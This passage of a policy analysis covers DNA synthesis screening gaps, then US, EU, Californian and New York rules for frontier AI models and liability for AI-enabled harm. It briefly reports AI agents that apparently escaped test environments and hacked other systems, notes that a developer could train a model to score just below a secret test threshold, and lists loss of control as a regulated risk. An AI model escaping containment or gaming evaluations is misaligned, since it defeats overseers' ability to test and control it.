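The European proposal is the most demanding. For any company with more than $15 million in annual revenue, the proposal's maximum fine would exceed the highest damages in S. 3741. But member states would carry out the audits, and some may be less thorough than others. New Zealand's screening rules are caught up in a wider dispute over genetically modified organisms, although Mehta and Hopkins describe no particular opposition to the rules themselves. Britain's guidance is similar in content to the 2023 American guidance, but nothing comparable to the American funding condition backs it.

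American screening rules could protect other countries more than those countries' own rules do now. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that the United States buys 30 to 40% of the world's synthetic DNA. Foreign companies would have to comply to sell to American customers, so Mehta and Hopkins think US regulation could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of all orders worldwide. This estimate is rough and assumes that foreign companies would screen all their customers, not only the Americans.

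China and India have no national screening policy. Some large Chinese manufacturers, including BGI, belong to the IGSC and attest that they screen, but distrust between the United States and China makes it harder to share information about suspicious customers. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* describes a 2024 technical standard as the first for screening orders that countries negotiated globally. The standard gives companies a common procedure, but no country has to adopt it.

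### What screening may miss

Even an ambitious programme would leave gaps. Sentinel Bio, a charity that funds work on DNA security, wants more than 80% of providers to screen by 2030, and 90% of providers to recognise sequences of concern in realistic tests (Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). If the 90% applied only to companies that screen, about 72% of all providers would catch a dangerous order (0.8 × 0.9). That would stop many careless buyers, but a determined one might keep looking, so Sentinel Bio also wants policies that don't reveal which providers are weak. Reports of suspicious orders also matter because a buyer refused by one company may try another.

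Benchtop machines weaken the system differently, because a laboratory that owns one does not need to order DNA. The 2026 policy will require new machines to run only jobs that an approved screening system has authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University told *Science* that many older machines are already in use. The policy encourages but does not require manufacturers to buy back or exchange these. Specialists have discussed the weakness since at least 2007, but Monrad and colleagues write that, as far as they can tell, nobody works full time on securing benchtop machines.

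Lists of known threats may miss sequences that AI tools design. In 2025 a Microsoft-led study, which AEI cites, found such gaps in screening software, and developers updated it. Mehta and Hopkins want future standards to test whether software recognises what a sequence could do, not only how closely it resembles a listed threat. NIST has been working on such tests for several years, with encouraging results. This approach depends on biology that has only recently become feasible, since in 2010 scientists could not predict from a sequence alone whether it would be dangerous.

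NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes SynthID Bio, Google DeepMind's proof of concept for watermarking AI-generated proteins without impairing their function. A DNA company could use the watermark to recognise where a design came from. But the method helps only if the design tool adds the watermark, and the developer of an open tool could not stop users from removing that feature.

Monrad and colleagues accept that screening may become less reliable than they once hoped, and say they would fund other work instead if it did. They are already starting work on other physical checkpoints, such as contract research companies and automated laboratories. In 2010, Gronvall welcomed voluntary guidance and advised against stricter oversight. She now considers screening necessary but only one measure among many, because there are other ways to obtain or alter a pathogen. She would put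 more money into vaccines and hospital preparedness.

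## Government rules in the United States and the European Union

Most safeguards on AI models began as companies' own decisions, which the companies can reverse. Governments have started to turn some of these safeguards into rules. The United States relies on a voluntary scheme led by an intelligence agency, whereas the European Union imposes legal duties and can fine companies that neglect them. California and New York have passed narrower laws.

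### What Executive Order 14409 sets up

President Trump signed the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June 2026. Models qualify for review based on hacking ability alone, so a model that could help someone design a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not qualify.

The process begins with a classified test of "advanced cyber capabilities". Three departments had 60 days to develop it, acting partly through the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian systems. The director of the NSA decides whether a model scores above the threshold for a "covered frontier model", after consulting CISA and several White House officials. As WSGR Data Advisor (2026) notes, this puts the review under national security officials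 instead of a civilian body such as the Department of Commerce.

A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building meets the definition. If it does, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together. The partners are meant to use their early access to strengthen critical infrastructure. Under the order, the 30 days end with the release to partners, so the public might wait longer, although press accounts often describe the period as a review before public release. An unsigned draft of the order had allowed 90 days, according to IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*.

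Developers do not have to take part. The relevant section of the order says it does not authorise any mandatory licence or permit for releasing a model.

Other sections address attacks more directly. The Treasury must set up a clearinghouse where AI companies and infrastructure operators coordinate to find software flaws and distribute fixes. CISA must give operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities easier access to defensive tools. The Attorney General must prioritize prosecuting, under existing laws, people who use AI to break into computers.

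### One director, a secret test and unnamed partners

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), by Mingyan Liu, objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. Nobody outside has the standing to catch a mistake. Other agencies help the director develop the test, but they all belong to the same administration.

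There is good reason to keep the test itself secret, since a developer that knew the questions could train a model to score just below the threshold, and a published test might show attackers which abilities worry officials most. Liu's proposal takes account of this by having federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the test. Government officials would still make the final decision. These centres already have secure facilities, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from AI developers. This review would take time, but the centres could do much of the work before a company submitted a model.

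Secrecy is much harder to justify for the choice of trusted partners, because a hacker gains very little from learning what kind of water utility qualifies. Liu wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology to publish criteria based on what an organisation does. Without them, a security company that officials leave out cannot tell whether it failed a test or lacked the right contacts. It also cannot sue under the order, which creates no enforceable rights. Anthropic publishes more about who may apply for its restricted models than the government does about its partners.

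The NSA also has its own interest, because it breaks into foreign networks as well as defending American ones, and a model that finds unknown flaws is valuable for both. Outsiders cannot check whether the agency passes on a flaw for repair or keeps it for later use.

### What has happened since June

The strongest federal action came outside the voluntary scheme. In June the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company took both models offline days after their launch. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity* (2026) reports that on 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Fable 5, the version with more safeguards, stayed offline. The same day, OpenAI said that, at the administration's request,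 it would limit its new GPT-5.6 Sol to customers the administration had approved, about 20 at first. OpenAI added that such a process should not become the long-term default.

Alex Stamos, a security expert at Stanford University, said that almost nobody in the cybersecurity industry saw a factual basis for the action against Fable. Restoring Mythos first looks odd, since it is the more dangerous model. The government could reply that a few vetted defenders were using Mythos, whereas Fable was open to the public, but it had published no test results by which to judge that reply.

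These events also make the scheme look less voluntary. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) suggests that Congress consider how the action against Anthropic might affect companies' compliance with the order. A company that has seen a rival lose two products in a week has a strong reason to cooperate. Conner's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (2026) goes further and treats the arrangement as licensing in practice.

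The White House said on 3 August that the voluntary framework was complete, but did not say what it contained or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). It briefed selected companies the next day. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the White House had no plans to publish the framework. It was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden as concerns about* (2026), and when Conner wrote in mid-October.

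Most of what outsiders know about the framework comes from leaks. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose a risk to national security. A person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that the framework doesn't clearly define either condition. During the review, the developer would reportedly keep the model in a high-security environment, log all access and limit its own employees' use. These measures could be a useful safeguard, because a thief or a dishonest employee might otherwise get hold of a powerful model before anyone had tested it.

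Open-weight models appear to fall outside the framework. This would be a serious gap, because the strongest ones are close behind the hosted models that officials want to see. Including them would be difficult, because most of the leading ones come from China, and a Chinese company is unlikely to give the NSA an unreleased model.

It is also unclear which companies take part. In June the White House was pressing Meta to join companies, including OpenAI and Google, that had already submitted models (Hale, 2026, *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*). In August the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" models but did not say which companies were participating (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). The public does not know whether the NSA has designated any models.

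Officials also told the Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, to pause its public reports on models while agencies put the order into effect, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. CAISI still published findings on the Chinese models Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 in July, but the public can download and test those models anyway. Official findings would be more useful for hosted American models, which outsiders cannot examine as freely.

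Work on defence has moved more slowly than the order's deadlines suggest. In July the White House announced a group for AI developers and providers of essential services to share information about flaws, according to Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). The Congressional Research Service notes that the order provides no new money and that the Treasury had not specifically requested any for the clearinghouse in the 2027 budget. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argues that cuts to federal agencies have undermined trust in the administration's ability to oversee AI.

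In October, a White House task force called the Super Intelligence Force began considering the wider question of how the government should handle advanced AI. Its charter, adopted on 15 October, gives it until about mid-February 2027. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force commissioned a study of AI risks that will include biosecurity, which the order's test leaves out. One of its leaders will build a system for AI companies to give early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The task force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting. CISA is not a member, and experts told Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force, CISA is conspicuously missing*, that the group could struggle to work with infrastructure operators as a result.

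The review shows officials what a model can do, but it makes an attack harder only if someone uses that knowledge to repair systems or strengthen the model's safeguards. Even Project Glasswing's head start left most of the reported open-source flaws unrepaired, so another 30 days would mainly help organisations that can already install repairs quickly. The clearinghouse could do more for a small hospital or waterworks, if somebody pays for it. The instruction to prosecutors may deter an extortionist in a country that cooperates with American police, but it will do little to deter a spy working for the Russian state.

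The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, takes a more favourable view. Its research director for frontier security, Brianna Rosen, says the order begins to lay institutional foundations that governments will need as AI advances. This is plausible because officials who have learned to test models for hacking ability could later apply the same procedures to biology, and by then they would have secure facilities and contacts at the companies.

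### The European Union's duties and powers

The EU's AI Act is a binding law. Its strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. These rules apply to any company that offers such a model in the EU, whatever its nationality. They also cover open-weight models, so the Act covers models that the American framework appears to leave out.

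Developers of these models must test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, explains these duties in more detail. Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that refuses, as Meta did in 2025, must still meet the duties and show in some other way that it complies.

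The code requires developers to assess four risks in every case. The first is help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, including help that significantly lowers the barriers for malicious people or makes an attack more damaging. The second is large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including on critical infrastructure. The third is the manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers. The fourth is loss of human control over a model, which is not a form of misuse.

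A developer first writes a framework explaining how it will judge these risks and which levels it would accept. Before it puts a model on the market, it normally sends the Commission's AI Office a report that gives the test results, explains why it considers the risk acceptable and describes the safeguards. The code also calls for outside evaluators to examine the model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer cannot find qualified evaluators. The developer sets the thresholds, as in the companies' own policies, but a regulator can now insist on questioning them, which no outsider could do before.

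After a model is released, the deadline for a first report depends on the harm. The developer has two days if the model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious security breach such as the theft of the model, ten days for a death, and 15 days for other serious harm to health, property or the environment.

These deadlines apply to harm or breaches that have already occurred. Anthropic's discovery of the chikungunya researchers would probably not have counted, because nobody was hurt and nobody stole a model. Inglesby's complaint that companies disclose such cases only voluntarily is therefore still largely true in Europe. Regulators would learn more if companies had to confidentially report serious attempts than if they had to report disasters, which regulators would usually hear about anyway.

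The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, require a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict a model's availability on the European market or withdraw it. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

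No known enforcement has yet concerned misuse. Reuters reported on 4 December, citing Bloomberg, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly within the month. Those investigations would concern AI agents that got out of test environments and hacked other systems without a malicious user directing them. They may still affect misuse indirectly, because they will test whether the Commission can examine how a company contains a model's dangerous abilities before release. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers that stage.

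The law could hinder attackers most where a company's safeguards are weakest. Claude's filters already go beyond what some competitors offer, so a European rule may add little to them, but some other hosted models are much less well protected. If the European Commission forced the developers of those models to improve their safeguards, someone whom Claude refused would have fewer other models to turn to. This depends on the Commission having enough skilled staff to recognise a poor safeguard in a long, confidently written report.

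Regulators cannot recall an open-weight model once it is published, so the time to intervene is before publication. But a developer that sends the European Commission an inaccurate report can publish the model before anyone there has finished reading the report.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the European Union's threshold, but most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, covers mostly the same companies and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

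| Rule | Who must comply | Deadline for reporting an incident | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | Nobody; developers volunteer | None | None |
| EU AI Act and its code | Developers of models with systemic risk | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| SB 53 | Mainly large developers | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation |
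| RAISE Act | Large developers | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as theft without meaningful human oversight; or escaping the control of its developer or user. New York's amended RAISE Act follows this definition, whereas its first version set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries.

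The definition excludes harm from information a model gives out if people could find it in much the same form elsewhere. This test of marginal risk is sensible for isolated facts, but it may be harder to apply when a model gathers scattered public facts and explains how they fit together.

The condition on human oversight leaves a larger gap, because the definition covers an AI acting on its own much better than it covers a criminal using one. In the Chinese espionage campaign of 2025, people approved the important steps while Claude did most of the work. A similar operation against a power grid could do billions of dollars of damage and still fall outside the definition because a person was supervising it.

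California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and a report when they release a new frontier model. They must also send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally, and report critical safety incidents. The law protects employees who warn of serious dangers. Each company decides what to promise in its framework, but the state can fine it for breaking those promises or for making false statements about catastrophic risk. The possibility of fines gives the public a better reason to believe a company's safety policy, although the state has less to enforce if the company promises little.

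Neither law makes a developer meet a minimum standard of protection against misuse. The first version of New York's law would have forbidden the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amendments replaced that ban with California's approach. Each company therefore chooses its own safeguards. Under the laws, officials, customers and rivals learn about those safeguards, and this exposure may shame a careless company into improving them.

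Federal pressure on state AI rules predates both laws. In its *2025 AI Action Plan*, the White House told agencies to consider a state's AI regulations when awarding discretionary funding, and to limit the money if those regulations might make it less effective. In December 2025, Trump also ordered the Justice Department to set up a group to challenge state AI laws in court. But a president's order cannot repeal a state law, which takes an act of Congress or a court ruling. In July, the Congressional Research Service still described one national proposal, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, as a discussion draft. Executive Order 14409 does not mention state AI laws. Both state laws therefore appear to have survived so far, but companies deciding how much to invest in compliance may be unsure how long they will last.

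### Who bears the cost

As with DNA screening, the fixed costs of compliance are a greater burden for small companies. If a compliance team cost $10 million a year, for example, it would take about 2% of revenue at a company just above California's $500 million threshold, but only 0.05% at one with $20 billion in revenue. California and New York address this by exempting smaller companies from most of the duties.

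Exempting small developers leaves a gap, because they can also publish dangerous models. The EU's threshold is based on the computing used to train a model instead of the developer's revenue, so it covers a small company with a very large model. Computing is a better basis for a rule about misuse because a model's usefulness to an attacker depends on its abilities, not its developer's revenue. But it is an imperfect measure, since better training methods can produce the same abilities with less computing.

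A voluntary scheme can also hurt companies that stay out of it. Nolan reports that smaller and open-source developers fear customers will prefer closed models that look "government-approved". Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) warns that federal influence could turn the review into an industry standard in practice. Companies would then bear much of the burden of regulation without published rules or a right of appeal. Representative Lori Trahan has co-sponsored a bipartisan bill, the FRONTIER Act, that would move oversight to a civilian body, where the public could see and question it. This would address the objection about secrecy better than the present arrangement does, although officials would still need to keep some test results confidential.

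### Liability for harm that someone else commits

The threat of paying compensation can also make a developer more careful. Under ordinary negligence law, an injured person has to show that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. Causation is difficult to show when a third party deliberately committed a crime, because the developer can blame the attacker, and the victim then has to show that the crime was foreseeable. A framework published under SB 53 could help the victim, because it would show which dangers the company knew about and what it had promised to do.

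Liability works best when the company expects to pay for the whole harm. Suppose a model adds a 1 in 10,000 chance a year of an attack that does $100 billion of damage, so the expected loss is $10 million a year. A safeguard that halves the risk for $4 million is a good investment for society. But if the victims have only a 20% chance of proving their case and the company can pay at most $20 billion, its expected payment is 0.0001 × 0.2 × $20 billion = $400,000 a year. The safeguard would save the company only $200,000, so it would not buy the safeguard if it considered only compensation. These figures are invented, but a real pandemic would bankrupt any developer. Liability is therefore better suited to thefts and disruptions than to the worst biological attacks, for which rules that apply before any harm occurs are more dependable.

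A 2024 EU directive also extends the law on defective products to software, and member states must apply it to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Victims will not have to prove negligence, and a manufacturer can't escape liability merely because a third party's act also contributed to the damage. It is less clear whether a court would treat a chatbot's harmful answer as a defect, since the directive does not treat mere information as a product.

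In the United States, recent attention has gone to reducing liability. President Trump's AI task force met on 12 November to discuss how operators of critical infrastructure could report attacks without fear of legal consequences, according to The Express Tribune's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026). It then recommended that federal agencies give companies at least 12 months of regulatory flexibility if they voluntarily report flaws and incidents in good faith. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a newsletter from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, adds that the task force wanted to make reporting requirements clearer and less repetitive and to better protect infrastructure operators from punitive action.

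Reports differ on who would benefit from the advice. Newsroom America describes relief for companies hit by AI-driven attacks, while Marchive (2026), in *IA : les États-Unis veulent laisser les modèles jouer en paix*, presents the advice as encouragement to be lenient with AI companies whose models carry out attacks. A water utility that fears a fine may hide a break-in and leave other utilities exposed, so protecting it could make the next attack harder. Protecting the model's developer, however, would weaken one of its reasons to prevent the attack. The same wording could cover both victims and developers, because a developer that reported a break-in by its own model might count as a company acting in good faith.

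A White House memo dated 7 December gives agencies 12 months to encourage voluntary reports and propose ways to ease the liability that reporting can bring (Stan, 2026, *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months to boost cyber threat sharing*). Companies remain responsible for repairing the flaws they report, which partly addresses the worry that they would become careless. The memo can't replace legislation entirely. A 2015 law protected companies that shared information about threats. Stan says its protections lapsed in January, but Constantin (2026) wrote in November, in *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting*, that the law would expire in December. A utility's lawyers may advise it not to report until Congress settles the matter.

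Johnson (2026) reports in *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* that Senator Ed Markey has proposed a different remedy, a federal board to investigate AI-driven hacks and failures of oversight at AI companies. Its findings could help victims who have no access to a developer's records. Other developers could also learn which safeguard failed, which companies and victims usually keep secret when they settle privately.
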